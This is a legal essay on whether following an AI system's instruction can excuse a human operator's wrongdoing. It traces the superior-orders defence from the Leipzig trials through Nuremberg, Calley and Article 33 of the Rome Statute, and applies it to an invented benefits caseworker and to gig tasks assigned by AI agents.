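# Can Following an AI System's Instruction Excuse a Human Operator's Wrongdoing?

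## What counts as an excuse, and what an AI instruction is

Soldiers, police officers and clerks have long argued in court that they did wrong because someone told them to, and judges have developed rules for such cases. The best known of these rules deals with superior orders, the plea that the accused acted on the order of someone they had to obey. Other rules deal with people who did not know what they were taking part in, or who gave in to threats. All of these rules were developed for cases in which a human gave the instruction and could, at least in principle, stand trial for it.

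Software now gives some of these instructions. Welfare agencies, insurers and armed forces use decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend an action to a human who formally decides. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have begun to hire people for jobs that require a physical presence. An AI instruction is any output that tells a person what to do, from a suggestion they may ignore to a directive they are penalised for not following. The operator is the person who carries out the instruction, approves it or allows it to take effect. Can the instruction excuse an operator who follows it and does wrong?

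In an invented case, a caseworker in a benefits office handles disability payments. Her AI system finds that a disabled man missed his medical review and instructs her to stop his payments. By law, an official must first consider the claimant's reason for missing the review. The man had a good reason. He was in hospital, and he wrote to the office to say so, but his letter is in the file as a scanned image that the system cannot read. The caseworker stops the payments, and the man goes three months without money and falls behind on his rent. The example leaves open whether she opened the letter and what would have happened to her if she had refused. Whether she has an excuse depends a good deal on both.

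### Four ways an instruction can help a wrongdoer

In everyday speech, almost anything the caseworker offers in her defence is an excuse. Lawyers use the word more narrowly.

A crime normally requires both an act and a mental element, the mens rea. Most ordinary criminal statutes in the United States require that the defendant acted knowingly, which, according to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, means being aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal, even if not aware that it was unlawful. Suppose the caseworker's country makes it a crime for an official to withhold a benefit from someone the official knows to be entitled to it. If she never saw the letter and thought the man had simply failed to turn up, she lacked that knowledge, so she did not commit the crime and doesn't need an excuse. The instruction serves only as evidence that helps explain her belief. The instruction helps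 her less if the offence requires only recklessness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* defines as awareness of a risk that one then runs without justification. And if she left the letter unopened because she suspected what was in it, a court may treat her as though she had read it.

Justification and excuse come up after the defendant has admitted the offence or been found to have committed it, as Ferzan explains in *Justification and Excuse* (2011). A justification is a reason to hold that the act was not wrong in the circumstances. If a thief had taken over the man's bank account and stopping the payments was the only way to save his money, the caseworker might be justified, but the justification would come from the theft, and the instruction would add nothing. A human instruction can sometimes justify an act by itself. A police officer who enters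 a house on a valid warrant does no wrong, because the law gives the judge power to authorise the entry. Software has no such power unless a statute gives its output legal force, and such a statute could not easily cover an output that breaks the law.

An excuse removes the blame for an act, but the act is still wrong. The Stanford entry gives the example of an intruder who threatens to shoot a householder unless she shoots a third person. Her wish to live does not outweigh the victim's right to life, so the killing remains wrong. If the law accepts her plea of duress, it is because nobody could reasonably expect more of a person in her position. On this account, which the entry takes from the legal philosopher John Gardner, she accepts that she was able to think and choose, and says that her choice was understandable. An operator who says "I was only a cog in the machine" is making a different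 plea, closer to the insane defendant's claim that they could not respond to reasons. A caseworker who was alert, trained and free to click either button will have trouble making that plea.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that a society may fairly enforce its laws only if people have a chance to avoid punishment, as Pomona College's *Hart's combined theory* summarises his view. Excuses protect wrongdoers who had no real chance to avoid it.

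Mitigation leaves the conviction in place but lowers the sentence. If the caseworker read and understood the letter but stopped the payments anyway because her manager disapproved of overrides, a court could convict her and still treat the pressure as a reason for leniency. Defendants often raise a failed excuse again as mitigation.

Whether an act is justified or merely excused affects other people. A victim may fight back against an excused attack, because it is still unlawful, but not against a justified one. The encyclopedia article *Justification* adds that the rules on accomplices also depend on the distinction. A textbook chapter, *Justification versus Excuse*, stresses that the law guides people who later face the same choice to take the justifiable path rather than the wrongful but excusable one. In the benefits office, a finding that the caseworker was justified would mean that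 her colleagues should do the same next time. If she was merely excused, the man was still wronged, and the office has to put it right.

They also affect who has to prove what. The prosecution must prove the mental element to win, even if the defendant stays silent. But as the Stanford entry points out, a court can properly convict without proof that duress was absent if there is no evidence of it. So a caseworker who acted under a threat has to bring it up.

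### Criminal, civil and disciplinary proceedings

So far the setting has been a criminal court, where the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The man is more likely to want his money back than a conviction. He can usually recover it by appealing the decision, without any finding about the caseworker's state of mind, because the decision was unlawful whatever she believed.

If he sues for the harm done by three months without income, he has to meet only the civil standard, showing that his case is more likely true than not. The test of fault changes too. Gervais and Nay write in *The Phantom Agent* that negligence depends on whether a reasonable person should have been aware of the risk, while recklessness requires actual awareness. So an honest belief in what the screen displayed might defeat a criminal charge but not a claim that a careful caseworker would have opened the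 letter. In practice the man would probably sue her employer, because employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Many countries restrict such claims against public bodies and their officials, which can leave him with only the appeal.

Disciplinary proceedings address the narrower question of whether the caseworker kept to the rules and standards of her job. Standards of proof vary between employers and professional regulators, though many use the civil standard or something near it. She can lose her job or her licence for carelessness that no criminal court would punish. An instruction can carry more weight here than in court, because an employer who told staff to follow the system will find it hard to justify sacking one of them for following it. But the same employer may be able to discipline a caseworker who refused, and that prospect is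 part of the pressure on her to comply.

### Four kinds of AI instruction

Whether an instruction helps excuse the operator depends partly on how it was delivered, including what happens if the operator does nothing and how burdensome it is to refuse.

With *advice*, nothing happens unless the operator acts. When the caseworker's screen shows "missed review, consider stopping payments", she can ignore it, and the payments stop only if she stops them. A chatbot's answer to a question is advice in this sense, however confident its wording.

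A *recommendation that takes effect unless the operator objects* reverses this. The system schedules the stop for Friday, and the caseworker has until then to block it. If she is busy or on leave, the man loses his money even though she has done nothing, and her wrong, if there is one, is an omission. Legal systems treat omissions differently. In the Stanford entry's example, a bystander who watches a stranger drown in a shallow pond commits no offence in London but commits a crime in Paris. Unlike the bystander, the caseworker has a job that gives her a duty to check, and a duty of that sort commonly makes a failure to act punishable by law.

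A *directive with a penalty for deviating* leaves the operator able to refuse but penalises her if she does. She may have to justify each override in writing, see her performance score fall, or risk dismissal. The software may log the refusal and even calculate the score, but people in the organisation decided that refusals should count against her, and other people will act on the score. Unlike advice, a directive of this kind therefore includes a threat from people.

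The last kind is *a paid task that an AI agent assigns to a stranger*. RentAHuman, a website on which AI agents hire people for physical work, launched in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). It soon had more than 11,000 job advertisements, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent that helped run a convention and paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low. The number of advertisements somewhat overstates the market's activity. The Ars Technica reporter earned nothing in two days. A preprint cited in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) examined 303 tasks on one such marketplace and traced 99 of them, about a third, to the software channels through which agents can post; people may have posted many of the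 rest by hand. Still, the preprint found tasks involving credential fraud and identity impersonation among the postings, so the legal problem is real.

Someone who takes such a task has no manager and no training, and loses only the fee by turning it down. But they usually don't know what the task is part of. Suppose an agent pays a passer-by ten dollars to hand in a sealed form at the benefits office. The form falsely reports that the disabled man has moved abroad, and his payments stop. The passer-by has helped cause the same harm as the caseworker, under no pressure and with far less chance of seeing what was wrong.

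### The instructor is not a legal person

In all four cases the source of the instruction cannot be guilty of anything. A legal person can hold legal rights and obligations, as human beings and companies do, and AI systems are not legal persons. Some American states have put this into law. The Utah Code (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for artificial intelligence. In April 2026 Tennessee enacted a law that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the word "person" in its code, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. Part of the motive is a fear of blame-shifting. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that the sponsor of an Oklahoma bill wanted to stop companies from moving "accidents onto the AI". The article criticises such laws as too categorical because none of them provides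 for review as the science develops.

Companies have no minds, yet courts convict them of crimes by attributing to them what their people knew and did, so an AI system's lack of a mind does not settle the matter by itself. Gervais and Nay think the law should resist extending this approach to AI systems, because criminal punishment presupposes something that others can blame and sanction in a morally meaningful way. They would attribute the system's conduct to the people and companies behind it. They also point out that in several American states an AI system can lawfully operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. An instruction might then formally come from a legal person that no human is running, though that legal person would be the company and not the software.

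When a human superior gives a criminal order, a court can clear the subordinate and still convict the superior. It can't convict an AI system. It is a mistake to conclude from this that the operator must be guilty because somebody has to be, or that the operator must be innocent because the decision was really the machine's.

Krook argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) that a court can convict the person who carried out a crime even when it cannot convict whoever assigned the task. A 2023 English case is consistent with this. A man told a chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen, and it replied that this was "very wise". The judge found that the encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but sentenced the man without deciding whether the system was itself culpable.

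The first mistake involves the doctrine of the innocent agent, a person who carries out part of another's crime without knowing the facts that make it a crime. Krook gives the older example of a husband who poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife, who passed it to their child. The child died, and the court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife. Krook also imagines an AI agent in the husband's place, sending different people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack and find out where a large sporting event will take place. Each errand is legal, and someone who knows only about their own has no guilty mind. If a human criminal set the agent to work, that person is liable for the plot. If the user asked for something lawful and the agent turned to crime unprompted, Krook sees a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody is liable. Gervais and Nay would narrow the gap by asking whether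 those who deployed the system consciously took an unjustifiable risk. Even if nobody else is liable, that is no reason to convict the person who ran the errand. Their guilt depends on their own act, what they knew and the pressure they were under.

Three tests apply to the caseworker. The manifest illegality test is whether stopping the payments was so plainly unlawful that any ordinary caseworker would have seen it. The knowledge test covers what she knew about the man's situation and what she should have found out. The coercion test is whether she faced a threat so grave that a person of reasonable firmness would have given in to it.

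## Superior orders in military and international law

Soldiers commit a crime if they disobey a lawful order, and may commit one if they obey an unlawful order. A civilian employee like the caseworker seldom faces this dilemma, because the worst her manager can usually do is dismiss her. The law on superior orders therefore developed mainly in trials of soldiers. Courts and lawmakers have taken three approaches to whether an order excuses the subordinate. The first holds only the superior who gave the order responsible. The second never excuses the subordinate, though the order may reduce the sentence. The third, which is more typical of national law today, excuses subordinates unless they knew, or should have known, that the order was unlawful.

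### Leipzig and Nuremberg

The jurist Lassa Oppenheim wrote in a 1906 treatise that when soldiers break the laws of war on orders, "the commanders alone are responsible". This is the classic statement of the rule. The Italian criminal lawyer Vallini (2026) points out in *Guidance Orders, Coercive Orders* that the rule never had a firm basis in national law in this absolute form. The German military code of 1872 came close, making the superior alone responsible unless the subordinate went beyond the order or knew that it aimed at a crime.

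After the First World War the Allies let Germany's supreme court in Leipzig try German suspects. In June 1921 it acquitted Karl Neumann, a submarine commander who had torpedoed the British hospital ship *Dover Castle*. He had acted on the orders of the German Admiralty and believed them lawful. Asked in the House of Commons whether Britain accepted the ruling, the Attorney General replied that German law treated superior orders as "a good answer to a charge" and that English law did not (Hansard, 1921).

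A month later the same court rejected the plea. In June 1918 another submarine commander, Helmut Patzig, torpedoed the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle*. He believed the British were using such ships for military purposes, but the attack violated his own Admiralty's policy, according to Quimbee's case summary, *In re Dithmar & Boldt*. Patzig then ordered his crew to fire on the lifeboats. Of the 258 people on board, 234 died, according to Press Association's *War Criminals*, a 1922 newspaper report. Patzig disappeared after the war, so the court tried two of his officers, Ludwig Dithmar and John Boldt, who had kept lookout during the shooting.

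The judges accepted that subordinates need not question their orders and can normally assume they are legal. But they held that subordinates cannot rely on this assumption when everybody, including the accused, knows that an order is against the law. They considered the killing of defenceless people in lifeboats one of the "rare and exceptional cases" where this was so, a phrase that a Nuernberg Military Tribunal quoted a generation later. The court sentenced both men to four years as accessories. Neither served his term, because former submarine officers helped both to escape.

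Under the German code, a conviction depended on what the accused knew. Neumann thought his orders were lawful and was acquitted. The judges treated the obviousness of Dithmar and Boldt's crime as evidence that they must have known it was a crime. Under later versions of the rule, obviousness alone was enough, so a defendant who failed to notice would still be guilty.

The Allies took a harder line in 1945. Article 8 of the Charter of the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg provided that an order from a government or superior "shall not free him from responsibility", though it could reduce the punishment. Just Security's *Obedience to Orders, Lawful Orders, and the Military's Constitutional Compact* (2020) quotes the opening statement of Robert Jackson, the American chief prosecutor, who explained why. Subordinates had pleaded superior orders, and superiors had pleaded that those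 orders were acts of state, for which no court could try an individual, so practically everyone involved in the greatest crimes had been protected. Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the German armed forces high command, argued that he had only done a soldier's duty to Hitler. The Tribunal found nothing in mitigation and sentenced him to death.

Ceccaroni notes in *Guilty of Obedience* that the United Nations tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda applied the same rule in the 1990s. The rule had been easy to apply at Nuremberg, where the defendants were senior and the acts were atrocities. It was harder to apply in the High Command case of 1948, when an American tribunal judged German generals who had, among other things, used prisoners of war to build fortifications. The law on using prisoners this way was unclear. On Vallini's reading, the judges cleared the generals of that charge because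 the orders were not plainly criminal, even though the tribunal's governing law excluded the plea of superior orders.

### The black flag and Calley

The best-known version of the conditional rule comes from Israel. On 29 October 1956, the day Israel invaded Sinai, the army brought forward the curfew in Arab villages near the Jordanian border to 5 p.m. Hundreds of people from Kafr Qasim were at work and had not heard about the change. Major Shmuel Malinki had told his officers to shoot anyone who was outdoors after the curfew, including people on their way home. Border policemen stopped the returning villagers and shot nearly fifty of them dead, many of them women and children. Several units in neighbouring villages had received the same order but let latecomers through.

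In 1958 a court convicted Malinki and seven others. Judge Benjamin Halevy distinguished merely unlawful orders from manifestly unlawful ones. Soldiers don't have to search an order for hidden legal defects, and they are excused if they obey one that turns out to be merely unlawful. But they must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, over which, in Halevy's image, illegality flies like a black flag. The longest sentence was 17 years, but after reductions and pardons all eight were free by 1960. The brigade commander who had imposed the curfew received only a token fine. The test therefore prevented the subordinates from using their orders as an excuse, but it did not hold their superior accountable.

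Halevy was also one of the three judges who tried Adolf Eichmann in Jerusalem in 1961. Eichmann, an SS officer, had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, and Israel hanged him in 1962. Israel's statute on Nazi crimes excluded the plea of superior orders, much as Article 8 had done, but the court found that Eichmann would have failed the ordinary test too. Fin-Jasper Langmack, a lawyer at the German Foreign Office, notes in Articles of War's *Superior Orders* that the judgment also refers to the black flag.

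American courts ask whether an ordinary person would have known that an order was unlawful. In March 1968 American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Lieutenant William Calley, a platoon leader, testified that his company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had ordered the company to kill everyone there. Medina denied this, and a separate court-martial acquitted him. The judge at Calley's trial told the panel, the military counterpart of a jury, that an order to kill the villagers was no defence if a man of ordinary sense and understanding would have known it was unlawful. In 1971 the panel convicted Calley of murdering at least 22 people and sentenced him to life. Later reviews reduced the sentence to ten years, and he spent little more than three in custody, mostly under house arrest.

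In *United States v. Calley* (1973), Calley's lawyers argued on appeal that this test was unfair to soldiers of below-average intelligence, and that the panel should have asked whether the illegality would have been obvious even to a person of very limited understanding. The majority of the Court of Military Appeals thought the choice of test could not matter in this case, since nobody could believe it lawful to kill infants and unarmed prisoners. Chief Judge William Darden dissented because he thought the test proposed by Calley's lawyers was correct. The choice of test could decide the verdict in less extreme cases.

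### Military codes today

The United States has kept the test from Calley's trial. Under rule 916(d) for courts-martial, people accused of any offence can argue in their defence that they were following orders, unless they knew the orders were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have realised it. The judge decides whether the order was lawful, and the panel decides whether a reasonable person would have realised it was unlawful, as Just Security explains.

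Australia's Defence Force Discipline Act 1982 has a similar rule for service offences, which are offences under military law. It excuses people who obeyed an unlawful order if they did not know it was unlawful and "could not reasonably be expected to have known". In *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, Walker-Munro takes this to mean that soldiers may presume an order is lawful if it is not clearly illegal and the superior had the authority to give it. On this reading, soldiers must ask for clarification if an order is ambiguous, and their rank, their experience and any emergency are also relevant. For war crimes, Australia's federal criminal code has a separate provision modelled on the Rome Statute.

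The two rules will usually lead to the same result, but not when the accused is very different from the ordinary soldier. Suppose an order is unlawful for a reason that only a lawyer would spot, and a military lawyer carelessly overlooks it. She has the American defence, because she did not know the order was unlawful and an ordinary person would not have known either, but she probably lacks the Australian one, since a court could reasonably expect her to know. A recruit with very limited understanding who misses something that ordinary people would see may be better off under the Australian rule.

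Neither rule helps a soldier much at the moment of decision. Maurer (2026) points out in *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law* that American military law does not exactly define an unlawful order. The Manual for Courts-Martial allows courts to infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and warns that subordinates disobey it at their peril. The exception is a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime. Disobeying a lawful order is an offence, but obeying an unlawful one is not a separate offence. Soldiers who are unsure therefore have a strong reason to comply.

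Maurer, a former army lawyer, uses the American attacks on boats of alleged drug traffickers in 2025 to show how wide the uncertain area is. According to press reports, American forces killed two survivors left in the water after the first strike. Maurer thinks an order to kill shipwrecked men was unlawful on its face. The general order to attack such boats is harder to judge. Most expert commentators concluded that the strikes were illegal. But the order reached the drone operator through the chain of command and concerned a military mission, and nothing in the Manual's account of lawful orders would have marked it as unlawful. An operator could therefore take part in an illegal killing and still have a good defence.

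Maurer proposes that Congress define unlawful orders, create an explicit duty to disobey them, and make it a crime to issue them knowingly or recklessly. The last proposal would partly address a problem seen in the Kafr Qasim case, where people below the brigade commander received heavier sentences than he did.

### Article 33 of the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), combines the strict Nuremberg rule with the conditional one. Langmack recounts that the negotiators disagreed sharply. One camp argued that an order to commit an international crime can never create a duty to obey, and that subordinates should have only the general defences, such as duress and mistake. The other camp, led by the United States, argued that soldiers who cannot assess an order in the confusion of war should not have to choose between disobedience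 and a war crime. Article 33 starts with the rule that orders do not relieve anyone of responsibility, then makes an exception that applies only if all of its conditions are met.

In a hypothetical example of how the conditions work, a sergeant tells a private to blow up a farmhouse to give the platoon a clear field of fire. Destroying enemy property is a war crime unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it, and here they do not.

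The defence of superior orders requires an order from a government or a superior, who may be a civilian. The ICC interprets "order" broadly, to include implied as well as explicit demands, whether addressed to a group or to whoever holds a particular post. According to Vallini's account of the court's reasoning, a civilian hierarchy qualifies only if it resembles a military one. The sergeant's instruction easily meets this condition, but an instruction from the caseworker's manager probably would not.

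The private must also be under a legal obligation to obey, and an instruction from someone who sounds official isn't enough. Vallini illustrates this with an Italian case, decided under Italy's own rule on orders. The captain of a civilian ship, the *Asso 28*, had rescued 101 people from a makeshift boat. A man who described himself as a Libyan customs officer told him to take them into Libyan waters and hand them to the coastguard, and he did. The captain had no legal obligation to obey the man, and the Italian courts convicted him.

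The private must also not have known that the order was unlawful. If he heard the sergeant say that the field of fire was a pretext for revenge on the owner, he has no defence, even if nobody else in the platoon could have guessed.

Finally, the order must not have been manifestly unlawful. The ICC holds that an order is manifestly unlawful if its unlawfulness would be obvious to a reasonable person in the circumstances. The private can't judge from his position whether the platoon needs the field of fire, so he probably has an excuse. He would have no excuse if the sergeant had told him to blow up the house with the family inside. Ceccaroni lists other war crimes that a subordinate might not recognise. The Statute prohibits poisonous gases and "similar devices", and an ordinary soldier can hardly judge what is similar. An order to strike a building may be criminal because the building is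 not a military target, but a subordinate may not know this, since commanders normally select targets and hold the information about them.

Article 33 also limits the defence by declaring all orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity manifestly unlawful. Suppose the private knows that the farmhouse belongs to members of an ethnic minority that the army is driving out of the region. Blowing it up may amount to persecution, a crime against humanity, in which case he loses the defence. The Dutch International Crimes Act of 2003 has the same exclusion (CJAD, *Manifestly unlawful order*). For other crimes under the Act, the defence requires that the subordinate believed in good faith that the order was lawful and that carrying it out was within the scope of the job.

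Ceccaroni defends the exclusion by pointing to the context of the crimes. War involves a great deal of lawful violence, and a war crime can be hard to tell apart from it. But a crime against humanity forms part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and those who know about the attack have at least a reason to doubt their orders. She admits that some cases fit her argument badly. Where the law itself discriminates, persecution may look like law enforcement, and an official can take part in an enforced disappearance merely by refusing to give a family information. Her argument shows that such people should make inquiries, but it doesn't show that the illegality was obvious to them, which the exclusion presumes.

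### The ICC's first ruling on Article 33

The ICC did not discuss the defence of superior orders until 26 June 2024, when it convicted Al Hassan Ag Abdoul Aziz Ag Mohamed Ag Mahmoud. The armed groups Ansar Dine and Al-Qaida in the Islamic Maghreb had controlled Timbuktu, in northern Mali, in 2012 and early 2013. Al Hassan was a central figure in their Islamic police, and residents testified that officers carried out his orders, according to Reuters' *ICC convicts Mali Islamist for Timbuktu atrocities* (2024). A majority of the judges found him guilty of war crimes and crimes against humanity (ICC, *Questions and answers*, 2024). He was sentenced to ten years in prison, and the ICC's *Reparations Order* (2026) deals with compensation for the victims.

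The 822-page Al Hassan judgment spends three pages, near the end, on superior orders. The judges thought Al Hassan's lawyers had offered so little support for the plea that they could have dismissed it for that reason alone. They still took a position on who can use the defence under Article 33 and for which acts, but because the outcome didn't depend on that position, a later chamber can depart from it more easily.

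The judges in Al Hassan treated the defence of superior orders as available to a member of an armed group. Some commentators had argued that only a state can impose a legal obligation to obey, which would deny rebels the defence. The judges did not expressly reject that argument, but they applied Article 33 to Al Hassan as though it were wrong. Langmack agrees with the judges. The groups in Timbuktu ran courts and punished disobedience severely, so it made little difference to a subordinate whether an international court recognised their law.

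Langmack objects, however, to the view that the defence covers only those who "commit" a crime, not those who assist or contribute to one. The judges took this view because Article 33 refers to a crime that a person has committed, and another article of the Statute distinguishes committing a crime from aiding it. Langmack replies that the Statute often uses "commit" for every form of participation. For example, it allows judges to issue an arrest warrant when there are reasonable grounds to believe that someone "committed" a crime, and nobody concludes that they cannot order the arrest of an accomplice. Earlier drafts of Article 33 referred to people who "acted" on orders, and the negotiators did not record why they changed the wording.

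The practical objection seems even stronger. Someone who organises supplies in a distant command centre may find it harder to recognise a crime than the soldier who fires the weapon, and has the same duty to obey. Yet on the ICC's reading, only the soldier can use the plea. Dithmar and Boldt, whom the Leipzig court convicted as accessories, could not have raised it. Vallini also finds this result paradoxical and looks for a more charitable interpretation. Perhaps the judges had in mind a subordinate who carries out a lawful order, such as to take weapons to a certain place, in a way that helps murderers, by leaving the weapons for them to find. Article 33 would not apply in that case, because the order itself was not criminal. But this explanation does not cover a superior who knowingly orders a subordinate to assist in a crime.

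The judges also held that an order to commit a war crime is always manifestly unlawful if the same conduct is a crime against humanity. Langmack admits that this looks convincing at first, because soldiers have to recognise only that an order is wrong, not which article of the Statute it violates. He objects that the negotiators excluded crimes against humanity from the defence as a concession to those who wanted no defence at all, not because they had found that such orders are always obviously unlawful. The states that insisted on the defence wanted it for every war crime. His historical argument is stronger than the judges', but under his reading a court could treat the same order as manifestly unlawful on one charge and possibly not on another, which would be hard to explain to a defendant or a victim. The problem comes from the compromise itself, because the Statute treats certain orders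 as manifestly unlawful whether or not their unlawfulness was obvious.

### Guidance orders and coercive orders

To explain why an order should excuse anyone when the law already has defences for people who were mistaken or under threat, Vallini distinguishes two ways an order affects the person who receives it. A guidance order tells people what is right, and a coercive order pressures them to obey. Most real orders do both. He rejects the idea that the order makes the act lawful. If it did, a woman who killed a soldier to stop him from carrying out an order to rape her could not plead self-defence and would be guilty of murder.

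Guidance can mislead people about the facts. Vallini imagines a pilot whose superior tells him to bomb a weapons depot that is really full of civilians. If the pilot does not know this, he lacks the intent that the crime requires. The order itself makes no legal difference, since a misread map would have the same effect. Guidance can also mislead people about the law, as when the pilot knows that he is bombing civilians but believes, because of the order, that it is lawful. Vallini thinks this case is much more common. Commanders need their subordinates to know what they are doing, and it helps if they also think it legitimate. In war, soldiers can no longer rely on the ordinary rule against violence to decide what to do, and an order gives them a clear rule in its place.

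Coercion also takes two forms. An order backed by a threat of death or serious injury falls under duress, a separate defence in the Statute. Vallini calls the other form instinctive obedience. Armies drill soldiers to act on command without stopping to think, partly because hesitation in combat can get people killed, so a soldier may carry out an order before asking whether it is lawful. The ordinary penalties for disobedience help create this reflex, but they don't amount to duress unless they are unlawful or grossly severe. Vallini concedes that a court will often find it very hard to tell whether a soldier acted from reflex or from fear of punishment.

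He argues that Article 33 codifies a separate excuse built from both elements. The coercive element is that the person must have been legally obliged to obey, which limits the excuse to people inside a strict hierarchy. The guidance element is that they must not have known the order was unlawful. Neither would be enough alone, because a mistake about the law normally excuses nobody and obedience does not excuse people who know they are committing a crime. But the mistake is easier to forgive when it comes from an order within a structure that discourages questions. The Statute's layout supports him, because the Statute deals with duress and mistakes of fact elsewhere, and its article on mistakes of law refers to Article 33 as an exception.

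The obvious danger is that the excuse would favour the most indoctrinated. In 1948 a military court in Rome tried Herbert Kappler, the SS officer in charge of the Ardeatine Caves massacre, in which his men had shot 335 people in reprisal for a bomb attack. The court reasoned that his "mindset" of prompt obedience made it uncertain whether he had knowingly followed an unlawful order. It convicted him of killing the fifteen victims beyond the number his orders covered, and sentenced him to life in prison. Vallini calls the reasoning about obedience untenable because the crime was so gross. On his theory, the excuse is unavailable if the order was manifestly criminal, which prevents such results. This requirement also means that the excuse will mostly benefit low-ranking people with little training, since a court can expect senior officers to recognise more orders as criminal.

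### Whether the excuse belongs in the law

The international lawyer Paola Gaeta argued in a 1999 article that customary international law, the unwritten law that binds all states, allows no such excuse. In her view, the Nuremberg rule had become the customary rule for international crimes and the conditional rule belonged to national legal systems, so Article 33 was a step backwards. She also argued that Article 33 was hard to justify on its own terms, because the war crimes in the Rome Statute are serious and clearly defined, so orders to commit them will always be manifestly unlawful.

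Vallini replies that the conditional rule had applied implicitly all along. Prosecutors at Nuremberg argued that Article 8 was nothing new, because no soldier had ever been able to rely on a plainly criminal order as a defence. In Vallini's view, the tribunals could state the rule in absolute terms because nearly all the crimes before them were obvious. It is hard to choose between him and Gaeta because their theories predict the same verdict in nearly every case that reached a court. They differ only over war crimes that are not obvious, and few judgments address those. The High Command case supports Vallini's theory, while the statutes of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, which repeated the absolute rule half a century later, support Gaeta's. Ceccaroni's examples of gases and target selection count against Gaeta's further claim that no order to commit a war crime could be unclear.

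Both sides assume that the worst crimes, at least, look criminal to the people who carry them out. Alette Smeulers, a criminologist at the University of Groningen, questioned this in a 2019 article on low-level perpetrators. She explains in Harvard International Law Journal's *Fireside Chat with Prof. Alette Smeulers and Dr. Thijs Bouwknegt* (2022) that her research found many low-ranking soldiers thought they were doing the right thing. People tend to trust legitimate authorities, and they look to others to see what is appropriate. When everyone around them takes part in an attack, they may conclude that it must be right. Under the law on crimes against humanity, however, knowing about the wider attack is part of what makes a person guilty. Vallini, who draws heavily on Smeulers's article, adds that superiors describe atrocities in euphemisms and that repetition makes the atrocities routine.

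Perpetrators have an obvious motive to say they meant well. The historian Thijs Bouwknegt, who has followed more than 150 atrocity trials, warns in the same exchange that defendants facing long sentences rationalise what they did. Smeulers accepts that perpetrators still had a choice, though often a narrower one than outsiders suppose, and she wants courts to put more of the blame on the leaders who made crimes seem right. Her findings undermine any inference that a soldier must have known an order was illegal because it plainly was, which is how the Leipzig court reasoned. At Kafr Qasim, some officers recognised that the order was illegal, while others with the same training carried it out. Her findings don't refute the manifest illegality test as a standard of conduct, since the law may demand that soldiers see what a decent person would see.

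There is little direct evidence about which orders ordinary soldiers will refuse. Maurer describes a survey of more than 700 American paratroopers in the late 1970s. Those most committed to the military were the most willing to obey lawful orders they considered immoral, but not orders that were definitely illegal, such as orders to commit war crimes. However, the survey specified which orders were illegal, and soldiers in the field have to work that out themselves. Maurer knows of no study of how they do it. He suspects from his own service that they consider the superior's rank, how routine the task is and how much they trust the person giving the order, none of which shows whether the order is lawful.

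## Whether an AI instruction can count as an order

A superior order requires someone with the authority to give it and someone with a duty to obey. The High Court of Australia has described this as part of military service, in which a higher-ranking member has the right to give lawful orders to a lower-ranking member, who must obey them. Walker-Munro, who quotes the judgment, points out that rank alone isn't always enough. A soldier could ignore an officer's order to walk his wife's poodle, because the errand has nothing to do with the soldier's professional competence.

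An AI system has no rank that empowers it to give orders. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), an article on generative AI and legal authority, draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz to list some practical abilities that an authority needs. An authority must be able to issue directives and communicate them to the right people, who must be able to tell what a directive requires without weighing the reasons for it. An AI system can meet these conditions, since "Stop the payments" is as clear on a screen as in a manager's email. But the article adds that legal authority always depends on a rule in a particular legal system that confers the power. Military law, for example, gives a sergeant the power to command a private. Unless a legislature passes a similar rule for software, nobody has a legal duty to obey an output merely because an AI system produced it.

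Whether an AI system could have moral authority is less settled. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) compare an AI system to a child who gives orders to her older siblings. They may play along, but her orders don't oblige them to obey. The comparison works if authority requires the capacity for moral responsibility, a question the paper leaves open. The paper also suggests that people may treat AI systems as authorities anyway. If an AI teacher did the job well and told pupils to hand in their homework, they and their parents might come to feel that the pupils ought to obey, and not only because the school had put the system in the classroom. Such a feeling can explain why an operator complied, but it would not satisfy a rule such as Article 33 of the Rome Statute, which requires a legal obligation to obey.

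### The human order behind the system

Usually, though, a person with authority has told the staff to follow the system. Suppose an artillery commander orders a gun crew to fire at whatever coordinates an observer radios in. The observer may have no power to command the crew, but the crew is still acting under the commander's orders when it fires. If a program replaces the observer, the crew can still base its plea on the commander's order.

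A court would then have to work out what the human superior ordered. If the benefits office told the caseworker to use the system as an aid and decide for herself, nobody ordered her to stop this man's payments. If the office told her to stop payments whenever the system says so, she acted on an order, but one that conflicts with the law, which requires an official to consider the claimant's reason first. A trained caseworker would probably know that. Stricter instructions to follow the system therefore strengthen her claim that she acted under orders, but also make it more obvious that the orders were unlawful.

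Many workplaces fall somewhere in between. An office's written policy might give the caseworker discretion while her managers rank staff by how rarely they override the system. She could argue that the ranking was the real order, and that it told her to follow the system. The ICC accepts implied orders, and a national court might do the same, but she would have to prove what her managers meant.

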